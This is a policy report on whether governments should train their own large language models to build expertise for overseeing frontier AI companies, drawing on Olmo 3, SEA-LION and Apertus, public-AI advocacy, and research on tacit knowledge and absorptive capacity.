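# Should governments train their own large AI models in order to understand frontier AI?

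## What does it mean for a government to train its own model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the most capable ones, called frontier models. These now write software, answer medical questions and carry out scientific research. Governments want to know what these models can do, how they fail, and whether the companies have taken enough care with them.

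Since 2023 several states, including Singapore, Switzerland, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, have also released or paid for models of their own. Some researchers and advocates argue that governments can learn enough to oversee AI companies only by training models themselves, because an official who has never trained a model cannot judge the people who do. Others answer that testing the companies' models teaches more for less money, and that a public model would be out of date by the time it was released and liable to become another competitor in an AI race. "Building" a model can mean anything from an afternoon's work to a national project, but both sides talk about it as if it were one activity.

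### Making a large model

Companies rarely publish how they make frontier models, so the clearest example comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released a family of models along with their data, code and training records. The larger of the two sizes has 32 billion parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

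The work starts with collecting text. For Olmo 3, the Ai2 team gathered web pages, academic papers and computer code, removed duplicates, and decided how much of each kind to include. The final mix contained about 6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the model would give the actual next token a slightly higher probability. The error is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the right token, so a probability of one half gives an error of one bit, a quarter gives two, and one in 1,024 gives ten. Over trillions of tokens the errors shrink, and the model learns grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token. Pretraining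 Olmo 3's larger model took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. That includes two short final stages on more carefully selected material, such as maths problems and very long documents. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions.

Post-training teaches the model that habit, and took roughly nine more days. The team showed the model examples of good answers, then pairs of answers, one better than the other. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which meant giving the model problems and rewarding success. Companies also use post-training to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory is less developed for this stage, so they ran each step several times with different settings. They lost at least a day of the final reinforcement-learning run, which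 lasted about five days, to instability.

The team relied throughout on evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. It could not try every idea at full size, so it tried ideas on small models first. But small models do no better than chance on many maths, coding and multiple-choice tests, so their scores don't separate good ideas from bad ones. The team therefore measured how many bits the model needed to encode the right answer, instead of counting right answers. That number can fall long before the model gets anything right.

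A company then adds filters, tools and a chat window to the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that contains models. Anyone who tests only the product is testing the model and these additions together.

### From using a model to building one

The least a government can do is prompt a company's model and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses an external regulator as its standard example of an investigator with only this access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) notes that testers with black-box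 access before release can find dangerous abilities and ways around a model's safeguards. But testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts. And when a model fails to answer a question about, say, a pathogen, officials may be unable to tell whether it lacks the information, has learned to refuse, or is being blocked by a filter.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download, resolves much of this. The official can read the exact probabilities behind each answer, watch the internal signals that produce it, and train away the model's refusals to see how it responds without them. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning more reliable than prompting for finding the upper limit of what a model can do. But the training data stays hidden. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) complain in *Apertus*, the report on Switzerland's public model,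 that open-weight developers often disclose little about their data beyond the number of tokens. An official may therefore establish that a model knows something dangerous without knowing where it learned it.

In continued pretraining, a team takes another developer's model and trains it on more text, often hundreds of billions of tokens in a national language. Officials learn first-hand who owns the text, what the filters remove, and how changing the mix improves one ability and weakens another. They still do not know what the model was trained on before they received it, so they cannot always tell whether an odd behaviour came from their text or the original developer's.

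Training a small model from scratch removes that doubt. The builder chooses all the text and can save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive moments in training. The builder can then investigate when a behaviour first appeared, or repeat the run with one ingredient left out. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used checkpoints from OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model family, to follow bias through every stage of training. But small models may lack the abilities that worry governments most, which is the weakness that troubled the Olmo 3 team.

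Training a large model from scratch can show a government those abilities as they emerge. It also brings the engineering problems that frontier companies face. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's account of training its largest Llama 3 model, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. More than half of those interruptions came from faulty chips or the memory attached to them. Training from scratch also takes far more computing than adapting an existing model. By the same paper's figures, Singapore's SEA-LION team used about 76,000 GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) to adapt a 70-billion-parameter model to Southeast Asian languages, while the Swiss team needed about 6 million to train a model of that size from scratch.

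| Activity | What officials can newly see | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a company's model | Its answers, refusals and obvious failures | Why it gave them |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | Internal signals, and abilities hidden behind refusals | The data and methods of the original training |
| Continued pretraining | How new text changes a model, and what such text takes to obtain | What the model read earlier |
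| Training a small model from scratch | The whole history of one model, from first token to last | Abilities that appear only in larger models |
| Training a large model from scratch | Those abilities as they emerge, and the running of a big cluster | What frontier companies do differently |

An outsider can climb most of this ladder without training anything if somebody else has released a fully open model, meaning the parameters together with the data, code and training records. For example, OlmoTrace (Ai2, 2025) takes an answer from one of Ai2's Olmo models and finds the training documents containing matching text. *AI Forensics* reserves the term "white-box access" for investigators who have a model's data and training pipeline as well as its parameters, and gives the model's owner as the standard case. A fully open release gives everyone nearly all of that access. It doesn't provide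 the experience of having made the training decisions, and the main dispute is over how much that experience is worth.

The claim that a model was trained "from scratch" is seldom quite true. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the ancestry of Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version, and found 409 earlier artifacts in chains up to eight steps long, partly because its makers had used other models to write and grade training text. *Model Maps* (2026) found that some Ai2 models described as fully open depend directly on closed ones. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) uses a stricter definition of "fully open" that excludes DR Tulu, a research agent with a published training pipeline, because its base model came without its full pretraining data and recipes. A government that trained a model tomorrow would probably rely on the companies' models at some stage, and its claim to know everything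 that went into its own model would need the same scrutiny.

### Who counts as the government

Ministries hardly ever train large models with their own staff. Lu and colleagues, several of whom worked on SEA-LION or Apertus, wrote their paper to help states choose between buying a model and building one. They use "government" broadly to include ministries and agencies, state-backed research bodies such as AI Singapore or the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates, and private firms over which the state has enough leverage to make them put national objectives first. They use "building" to mean controlling how a model develops, whatever the legal form of the organisation that does the work.

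Their scheme ranges from buying to building, with hybrids in between. A state buys when it pays a company for each use of a model or rents a private copy. It builds when it trains a model from scratch. Adapting an open-weight model also counts as building, because the state then controls the result. Hybrids include licensing a company's base model and post-training it on government machines, or setting up a joint venture that keeps the hardware and data in the country.

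A state deciding what to deploy has good reason to care about who controls a model, but control is a poor guide to who has learned anything from training it. The Apertus report lists universities, research institutes, the national supercomputing centre and a law firm as its contributors' employers, but no ministry or regulator. That list makes Apertus a public model by any ordinary standard, but it does not show whether the people who supervise AI in Bern know more than they did before.

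It matters which kind of institution builds the model, because the knowledge gained is held mostly by the people who do the work. A team inside a ministry works close to the officials who write the rules, if the ministry can hire one. A national laboratory employs public servants and can handle secrets, though its first duty is often to science or defence. Universities publish freely, but their best students leave, many of them for the companies that need overseeing. A state-backed firm has commercial reasons to keep what it learns to itself, perhaps even from its own regulator. In each case, somebody has to bring the knowledge to the regulator through a secondment, advice or a change of job. If a programme doesn't provide for this, the regulator may learn nothing from it, even if the model is good.

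Owning a share of an AI company is also different from training a model. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, attacks the senator's proposal for a 50% federal stake in AI firms. Shares would give the government votes and dividends, but it could hold them for decades without anyone in government learning how to train a model.

### Four reasons to build

States give several reasons for wanting a model, and each calls for a different amount of building.

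Improving public services requires the least training. An agency that wants to answer citizens' letters or search its own files can usually buy a model and connect it to a private database, without training one itself. Lu and colleagues describe a Singaporean skills agency that analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way.

Protecting a national language and culture requires more. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) reviewed model projects backed by seven governments and found that their most commonly stated aim was to protect national languages. The concern is reasonable. When asked for the date of National Day, a model from Taiwan's national academy gave 1 October, which is China's. Still, continued pretraining of an existing model is often enough. Taiwan's government model, TAIDE, and the second version of SEA-LION both started from Meta's Llama.

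The reason politicians give most often in speeches is independence from foreign suppliers. A sovereign model is one that a state controls, or can at least rely on, without the consent of a foreign company or government. Chavez quotes Australia's science agency on the danger that foreign models might be "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". Governments that want this independence usually hope for jobs and investment as well. Running an open-weight model on a government's own machines is also a cheaper substitute here, at least in part, because nobody can recall the model once it is there.

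The remaining motive is expertise for oversight, which means knowing enough about how companies make frontier models to ask them the right questions and notice a bad answer. This motive is surprisingly hard to find in the programmes' own accounts. Chavez suggests that building a model could earn a country a say in international AI governance, but presents this as a possible benefit, not as anyone's declared goal. The framework of Lu and colleagues has seven dimensions, from sovereignty to cost, and none of them is the ability to supervise other people's models. The closest idea in their work is "capability debt", which means that skill in training models accumulates only through practice, so a state that waits will find it harder to catch up. SEA-LION's builders do name expertise as their main motive, but they mean the skill to train models and a strategic position in the industry. A regulator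 needs some of the same knowledge, but it doesn't need to build a top-ranked model. It also needs to know things a builder may never learn, such as how to tell when a company's safety tests have been too easy.

The rest of this report judges each programme by whether it builds the government's expertise for overseeing AI. A government may spend its money well on a model that works excellently in Khmer and still be no better at judging a frontier company's claim that its latest release is safe.

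### Why the question sharpened in 2026

In February the *International AI Safety Report* said that policymakers know little about how developers make, safeguard and test most of the advanced models, and least of all about models that companies use only internally. This is a reason for governments to build expertise, and it applies to the US government as much as to any other.

Politicians were worried about access. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two most advanced models, days after their release. *Anthropic lifts export curbs as AI sovereignty fears grow* (Tarre, 2026) reported by 3 July that the controls were gone, but the alarm continued. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) records calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders. The United States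 Studies Centre in Sydney pointed out that Australia had already waited two months for an earlier Anthropic model, and that the White House was deciding who could use OpenAI's newest one. The centre still advised bargaining for access instead of training frontier models, because none of the countries that had spent heavily on domestic AI had matched the leading American or Chinese models.

All this bears most directly on independence, though much of the debate since has treated the different motives as one. Allas (2026), in *AI and sovereignty*, objects that training frontier models, owning data centres and having the skills to understand AI are separate things, each with its own cost. But the June order also affected oversight, because a government that relies on testing needs models to test, and governments outside the United States had just seen another state withdraw the most important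 ones.

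## Why might building a model teach what testing one cannot?

Testers can find out what a finished model does, but not what its developer tried and abandoned or what a safer version would have cost, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist. A regulator mostly has to ask the company about these things. Advocates of government-built models think only someone who has trained a model can judge the company's answers, though most of them make this point in passing while arguing for something else.

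### What the advocates of public AI promise

Their proposals are usually called "public AI". In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) define this as publicly accessible AI models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. They make the learning argument more firmly than other advocates. They write that building AI gives institutions "indispensable practical experience", the first advantage they list over other ways of regulating. Even for a state that regulates AI companies as strictly as water or electricity suppliers, they write, "there is no replacement for actually building AI". But they give the claim a single paragraph and offer no example of a regulator who learned something this way.

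Vincent and colleagues also concede that people will ignore a public model unless it is good, or at least competitive with private ones. Yet they think a government may still develop expertise by building a model that people ignore. If they are right, a government that only wants the expertise doesn't need a popular model, and perhaps doesn't need a very capable one.

Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024), in *How Public AI Can Strengthen Democracy*, proposed that the government run its own models for a different purpose, which was to make companies match them on price, quality and ethics. They called this a "public option", a term from American healthcare. The agency in charge would be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. They treat expertise as something the agency would need, and say little about any the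 government would gain. Sanders and Schneier returned to the idea in June 2026 in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, a response to the senator's (not the co-author's) plan for a federal stake in AI companies. They held up Switzerland's Apertus as a better way to put pressure on companies, while admitting that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. They describe public AI as complementary to direct regulation, but they don't say that it would make regulators any better at regulating.

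*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal, puts more weight on expertise. The US government has for years paid contractors to do its technical work, and Sitaraman and Pascal think that staff who build AI systems themselves would also be better judges of what contractors offer and charge. They also argue that companies invest far too little in safety research and that the government should be at the cutting edge of it, so public employees and independent researchers need the means to build and test frontier models. This is the most demanding form of the learning argument, since a small or outdated model wouldn't be enough.

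Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, answered them in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024). Lockwood points out that the models that could do large-scale harm will belong to companies, so anyone who wants to make them safer has to work with those companies, even if the government has built its own. Training a parallel set of frontier models would be very expensive and still leave that work to do. This is a strong reply to the claim about safety research, but a weaker one to the claim about buying, because a customer can learn to judge a product by making a cheaper one.

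The Public AI Network (2024), a campaigning group, lists public-sector capacity as one of six reasons for public AI in its white paper. It writes that regulators struggle to keep up with companies that know more, hold more data and act sooner. Public projects would create jobs for technologists who don't want to work for those companies, and some would later take what they know to regulators, the civil service and private firms, which the network calls a "virtuous revolving door". None of the other advocates explains how the knowledge would spread beyond the projects. In Britain, Haydn Belfield had already called for a "BritGPT" in a 2023 briefing for the group Labour for the Long Term, but its subtitle presents the idea as part of the country's "AI Industrial Strategy".

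Harvard's Ash Center, which also promotes public AI, recommends that governments build expertise by recruiting technical staff, training civil servants and sharing knowledge between agencies. A government could do all of this without training a model, so anyone who thinks it should also train one has to show that doing so would add something.

### The argument in four premises

The advocates never set the argument out in full. It needs four premises:

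1. Overseeing AI companies takes judgement about how models are made, as well as about how they behave.
2. Some of that judgement is tacit, which means that nobody can fully write it down.
3. People gain tacit knowledge through practice.
4. What the builders learn reaches the people who regulate.

If all four are true, a government that trains models will oversee companies better than one that doesn't. It doesn't follow that the models need to be large, or that the improvement is worth the money.

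Whether officials need to judge how a model was made depends on the rule they are enforcing. Suppose a law forbids companies from releasing a model that gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Officials can enforce it with good testers and a few chemists, and the training method hardly matters. If the law instead requires companies to take reasonable precautions during training, someone has to decide which precautions are reasonable, and the company knows far more about that than officials do.

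Knowing something about how a model is made also helps in testing it. Vincent and colleagues observe that companies now reveal very little about the design of their products, such as whether a chatbot uses several models or which filters a prompt passes through. Outsiders may therefore misread even carefully collected results. So the premise that building teaches what testing cannot is weakest for rules about what a product may do, and gets stronger the more the rules cover training. People who prefer rules about products have less need for people who can build models, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, advises governments to concentrate on testing instead.

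### How much of the knowledge is tacit?

The best-known evidence about tacit knowledge in large technical projects comes from nuclear weapons. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied how states learned to design them. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and send in a document. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody can. For example, most people can ride a bicycle, but few could teach someone else to ride using only a list of instructions.

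The physicists who started the American bomb project expected the design to be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because there would be too little to do. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 one of the physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also tried to copy it. Although several British scientists had worked on the original, the copy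 took longer than the American project and came out significantly different.

The Soviet case is hard to interpret because the country also had to produce plutonium after a ruinous war, which alone could explain much of the delay. The British case is more instructive for a government that hopes to hire its expertise. Britain had people who had been at Los Alamos, but they weren't enough, because the practical knowledge was spread among thousands of people who each had only part of it. Two or three engineers who leave an AI company for a ministry would presumably also bring only part of the knowledge.

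Training a language model differs from building a bomb in that engineers can copy software exactly, but not the skill of machining metal. With enough chips, another team could repeat much of Ai2's work on Olmo 3. Sanders and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the essential techniques "have been well established". That supports their case that a government could build a model, but it also means the government would learn less by building one. Lockwood, who thinks a government can't compete at this, stresses that the expertise is specialised and very different from ordinary government IT. If that is right, a government would learn more by building a model, and would find it harder to learn the same things any other way.

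The tacit part is probably judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full size, or whether an unstable run will recover by itself. Designers at the weapons laboratories relied on similar judgement. They ran simulation programs of up to a million lines on the world's most powerful supercomputers, but they were emphatic in interviews with MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs hadn't removed the need for human judgement. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers at the time. The Olmo 3 team's repeated post-training runs suggest that AI developers also work partly by feel, but this is weaker evidence than four years of failed copying, and nobody has measured how much of the skill could be taught in writing.

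### Do officials have to practise it themselves?

Everybody in the bomb story was trying to make a bomb, whereas a regulator only has to judge what other people make and may need less expertise. The sociologists Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, separate two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can discuss that work knowledgeably with those who do it, but cannot contribute to it. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes this second group as sharing some of the practitioners' tacit knowledge.

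This kind of expertise is common. Physics World gives the example of managers and peer reviewers, who regularly make decisions in fields they haven't trained in. If research managers can allocate money sensibly among experiments they couldn't perform, officials may be able to question an AI company without having trained a model. The premise that tacit knowledge comes from practice is then incomplete, because some of it also comes from spending a long time with people who practise.

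It is unclear how long officials would need to spend with people who train models. A reviewer for American Scientist complained that Collins and Evans give a political official no way to tell how much interactional expertise would be adequate. If nearly all the people who train large models work for the companies, officials will learn the language from the firms they supervise, and will probably pick up those firms' ideas of what is difficult and what is reasonable. A public team would give officials somebody else to talk to, which seems a better argument for public building than the claim that officials must train models themselves. But a university group or a non-profit like Ai2 would do the same, and in that case the government only needs to make sure that such groups survive and that its officials spend time with them.

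### What a firm learns from its own research

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) asked why firms that do their own research also make better use of other people's. Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it for profit, and they argue that it depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Related knowledge also helps individuals learn. Students who already knew the programming language Pascal, for example, learned another language, Lisp, much more effectively than students who started with Lisp. A firm's research therefore produces new knowledge and also helps its staff understand what others have found.

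A simplified version in symbols is

*K* = *R* + *γ*(*R*) × *E*

where *K* is the knowledge the firm can use, *R* is what its own research has found, *E* is what everybody else has found, and *γ* is the share of *E* that the firm can absorb, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with *R*. Doing more research increases the first term directly and the second through *γ*.

A regulator gets much less out of the first term, since it has no product to improve. Nearly all the benefit of building must therefore come through *γ*, which can also be raised in other ways, such as the advanced technical training for staff that Cohen and Levinthal mention. Suppose, for illustration, that outside knowledge amounts to 100 units and a regulator can absorb 10 of them. Training a model would raise that to 30, a gain of 20. But if courses and secondments would have raised it to 25 anyway, the model adds only 5.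 Advocates of building tend to cite the total gain, but the decision depends on how much building adds beyond those alternatives.

Cohen and Levinthal expect a firm's own research to matter most where outside knowledge is complex and hard to learn. Where anyone can absorb that knowledge without special expertise, the firm's research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity. Frontier AI is surely closer to the first case, which supports the argument for building. So does an effect they call lockout, in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise which developments are important, and so sees no reason to start again. Lockout resembles the "capability debt" of Lu and colleagues but adds a reason why nobody notices the problem. Cohen and Levinthal call it an irony that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to see how valuable it is, and a regulator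 where nobody has trained a model may be just as unaware of what it's missing.

The comparison between regulators and firms is limited because they get outside knowledge from different sources. Firms can learn from university laboratories, suppliers, and competitors whose findings leak out. A regulator learns mainly from the companies it supervises, which can withhold information and have an interest in how officials interpret the rest. Absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, doesn't help with a document that the company hasn't handed over. A regulator needs legal powers to obtain it, and building a model doesn't provide them.

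Practice can also narrow people's thinking. Cohen and Levinthal warn that learning by doing makes a firm better at what it already does, but may reduce the variety of knowledge it needs to understand something new. They connect this with the "not-invented-here" syndrome, in which a close-knit team stops taking outside ideas seriously. A government team that had trained one model in one way might well judge every company by its own methods, and assume that what failed for the team would fail for everyone. The risk is greater if the team's model was far smaller than the ones it has to judge.

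They also think brief exposure does little good. They cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who found that if people stop practising one kind of problem before they have reliably learned it, little of the skill carries over to the next. A ministry that trains one model for a launch event and then disbands the team would be paying for this kind of brief exposure.

### From the builders to the regulators

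A team with years of practice helps a regulator only if the two meet. Sitaraman and the policy analyst Karun Parek later examined public AI programmes in nine countries and sorted them into outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*. If a state outsources the work, its staff may learn mainly about contracting.

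The Public AI Network's answer is the revolving door, but its white paper acknowledges that staff can also leave for companies. Lockwood expects most of the movement to be in that direction, since a government that trains AI specialists has to keep them when companies make offers.

Suppose some model-builders do join the regulator. Cohen and Levinthal describe gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues. They argue that a gatekeeper isn't enough if the colleagues lack the background to understand the translation, and in a technical field they may need a lot of it. So one former model-builder in an office of lawyers will probably become the person everybody asks, and the lawyers won't be able to answer technical questions when that person is away. Newcomers also take time to become useful. Cohen and Levinthal cite research that found considerable delays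 before new technical staff fitted into a firm's work, partly because they had to learn how the firm operated and what it needed. A model-builder would have to learn what a regulator can lawfully demand and what evidence would stand up in a dispute.

All of this favours building the model inside the regulator, or very close to it. Most advocates instead propose something like a national agency or a research consortium that serves the public at large. For oversight, a team of ten in the regulator's building might be worth more than several hundred people at a supercomputing centre in another city, although the larger team would make a much better model.

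Lockwood offers a partial counterexample to the idea that a government has to make things itself to understand them. The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation rely heavily on contractors to make the chips and assemble the machines for their supercomputers, yet they have advanced science with them for decades. Their scientists learned by working with the machines every day, however, and a regulator can't always do that with a model whose inner workings the company keeps secret.

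### A developer's claim about dangerous data

Suppose a regulator wants developers to keep detailed laboratory instructions for making dangerous viruses out of their training text. A developer replies that this would ruin the model.

A tester can establish that the present model knows the instructions, and can measure how well it answers ordinary questions about biology. But the developer is talking about a different model, one that never read the material, and the tester has no such model to examine. Somebody who had run this kind of training could ask:

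- How did you choose what to remove, and how much harmless text went with it? Say that dangerous text makes up one token in 10,000 of a 6-trillion-token collection, or 600 million tokens. A filter that also rejects 2% of the harmless text will throw away about 120 billion harmless tokens, 200 times as many. If most of those come from biology and medicine, the clumsy filter may have done the damage.
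- Did you put other text in its place? If not, the filtered model has read less than the original, and that could explain part of the difference.
- How far apart are two runs when you change nothing except the random numbers at the start? A loss smaller than that gap may be chance.
- How big was the model you tried this on, and what did you measure? If it was small, its test scores may mean little, but the error in bits, subject by subject, would show whether it got worse at everything or only at virology.
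- At which stage did you filter? Removing the material from the short final stages of pretraining is a different experiment from removing it throughout.
- What else did you change in the same run, and can we see the logs?
- Do you mean that a filtered model would be worse, or that you would have to train this one again?

The last question may be the most useful. Vincent and colleagues point out that retraining a whole model to remove an improper item from its training data may be impractical and enormously expensive. That is a good reason to leave an existing model alone, but it has no bearing on what the developer puts into the next one. A developer could use the word "ruin" in both cases without strictly lying.

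A careful reader of the Olmo 3 report could have come up with several of these questions, and any tester can ask them now that they are written down. To that extent they are explicit knowledge and give the learning argument little support. Experience matters more for judging the developer's answers. If a developer says that the error rose by a hundredth of a bit per token across all subjects, and that this is a disaster, someone who has watched a dozen training runs has a sense of how much extra training would offset the increase. A newcomer has to take the word "disaster" on trust or find an adviser who doesn't work for the company.

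It would be better still to train the same model twice, once with the dangerous text and once without it. Researchers have begun to do this with small models, but the developer can reply that the damage appears only in large ones. Testing that claim would mean training two large models, which would take about 12 million GPU-hours at the size of the Swiss model. A government that had trained only one large model couldn't settle the matter, because it would have nothing to compare that model with. For this dispute, at least, a regulator would learn more from a team that can run many small experiments than from one national model.

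### Does the state have any business building AI?

Some people think the state should stay out of AI development whatever it might learn. *The government has no business in AI*, a 2026 opinion piece from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, gives mostly practical reasons, though its title suggests an objection of principle. It opposes a "public option" proposed by the journalist Ezra Klein and a senator's plan for public ownership. It argues that government is good at running programmes under fixed rules, such as posting pension cheques, but can't keep pace with technology companies, so its model would be obsolete before it was finished. The government would also have to compete with the richest companies in history for scarce chips and even scarcer engineers. Politicians would then fight over which district got the data centre, and add requirements for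 union labour and American-made equipment.

The advocates had already answered much of this. Sanders and colleagues point out that federal agencies run space observatories, particle colliders and nuclear weapons programmes, which are among the most sophisticated technical projects in the world. They concede that the Webb space telescope cost billions of dollars more than planned and took decades longer, but argue that private projects also run late and that a government can keep paying through failures that would make a company give up. They don't want the state to replace private AI, and they expect it to hire contractors for part of the work.

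Both sides cite Healthcare.gov, the federal health insurance website, which failed badly at its launch in 2013. The Competitive Enterprise Institute treats this as proof that government can't build complicated software. Sitaraman and Pascal blame the government's reliance on contractors instead of skilled staff of its own. Lockwood thinks we can learn very little about frontier AI from a website, and this seems right. The telescope isn't much better as evidence, because astronomers could wait for it, while a language model that arrives ten years late is of no use to anyone who wanted a competitive product.

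Obsolescence is a weaker objection to a programme that exists only to teach, because an official can learn how filtering affects a model even from one that the public would not choose to use. The bidding war for engineers is a more serious problem, because without good engineers nobody would learn much from any model.

A better objection of principle comes from Sanders and Schneier's own argument against the senator's plan. They argue that a government that owns shares in AI companies profits when those companies grow, and will be tempted to relax the rules for them. A government that offered its own model to the public would have a milder version of the same conflict of interest. Its officials would be writing safety rules that their colleagues' model had to meet, and could make things easier for the public model or harder for its rivals. The usual remedy is to keep the two groups apart.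 But the case for learning by building depends on their working closely together, so separation strict enough to avoid the conflict would also cut the regulators off from most of what the builders had learned. A small model that stays inside the regulator avoids the problem, because the government would have no public model to favour.

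## What did Singapore and Switzerland learn by building?

SEA-LION and Apertus offer unusually good evidence of what people learn by building a model, because members of both teams have written down what they learned. Lu and colleagues end their framework with answers from leaders of both projects. Neither government set out to train regulators, so anything a regulator gained would be a by-product.

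### Singapore stops training from scratch

In late 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, Singapore decided to build a model. Lu and colleagues write that the wish for expertise mattered more in this decision than the worry about sending sensitive data to foreign companies. AI Singapore released version 1 of SEA-LION in late 2023 as a proof of concept, with two small models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The team trained them from scratch to go through the whole process itself.

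AI Singapore also had legal reasons for not adapting Meta's models. The licence of the first Llama model banned commercial use, and AI Singapore wanted businesses to adopt SEA-LION. Leslie Teo, who leads the work, told Computer Weekly that the team decided against adapting Llama 2 because Meta hadn't disclosed its training data and users might face copyright claims. Southeast Asian material made up 13% of SEA-LION's training text, compared with 0.5% of Llama 2's. *Singapore Wants To Train Its Sea-Lion AI Model Ethically* (Mah, 2024) reports that the government set aside US$52 million for a larger national programme based on SEA-LION.

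By version 2, several developers had released good models with permissive licences, though these were still weak in Khmer, Burmese and Lao. Companies were also training on far more text than a government team could lawfully collect. AI Singapore therefore switched to continued pretraining of other people's models, starting with an 8-billion-parameter model and reaching 70 billion in version 3. Version 4 dropped to 27 billion because users in the region complained that large models cost too much to run, and the team concluded that it didn't need to compete with frontier models. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, reports that version 4 added about 500 billion tokens in eleven languages to Google's Gemma, and about 100 billion in seven languages to Alibaba's Qwen.

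This brought back the problem that version 1 had avoided, because the team no longer knew what data its models had been trained on before it received them. AI Singapore has since also made a version of SEA-LION from Apertus. Teo told Swissinfo in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) that researchers sometimes need to "know exactly what data was used and how it was trained". Apertus gave Singapore a model with known training data and methods, without Singapore having to pay for the original training run.

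In September 2026 the models grew again. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes versions with 30 and 120 billion parameters, both adapted from Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger one uses only 12 billion of its parameters for each token, so it takes less compute to run than its size suggests. Its continued pretraining took just under eight days on 32 chips, and its post-training took about another day on 112 chips. The two stages used roughly 8,700 GPU-hours in total, about one seven-hundredth of what the Swiss team used for its main run.

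Nvidia had done most of the work, and it also contributed to the later stages. In post-training, the Singapore model generated an answer, a much larger Nvidia model assessed it token by token, and the training program moved the Singapore model's probabilities towards the larger model's. The team then merged the result with one of Nvidia's finished models. Singapore's programme began by doing everything itself, but it now relies on a single American company, Nvidia, for its starting model, its teacher model and part of its final parameters.

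The team has gained different skills in return. It built a system that ran about 3,000 AI agents at once and trained the model on what they did. Companies use post-training to teach models to refuse requests and use tools, so an overseer might learn more about how current models behave from this work than from version 1, though they would have learned more about where a model's knowledge comes from with version 1.

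The new version also showed that more text cannot fix every weakness. Its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, came from Nvidia and splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. A context window of 128,000 tokens therefore holds only as much Khmer as a window of about 26,000 tokens did before. The team kept Nvidia's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing parameters that Nvidia had already trained.

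Even so, on the team's own set of tests the larger model improved from 5 to 31 points out of 100 in Burmese, and from 22 to 56 in Tamil. The smaller model gained much less, although it was trained on 150 billion tokens of new text and the larger one on only 33.5 billion. The team thinks the extra size helped, but the two models also differed in their starting points and amount of post-training. The improvement in Filipino is also hard to interpret. The team included no Filipino text in continued pretraining and attributes any gain to other languages and to general improvement, but its post-training examples did include Filipino. Builders know what went into a model, but they often have to guess what effect each part had unless they repeat the run with one thing changed.

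### Is it better to start early?

Version 1 is a good example of the early start that Lu and colleagues recommend. Their case rests partly on capability debt, the disadvantage that builds up from putting off practice. They think it can make catching up more expensive even while computing gets cheaper, because a late starter also lacks data pipelines and partnerships.

Lu and colleagues also appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. A government can run a small training pilot, write tests in its own languages or set up a trial computing cluster. None of these commits it to a large model, but each makes a large model easier to build later. They complain that static comparisons of the cost of buying and building often leave this benefit out.

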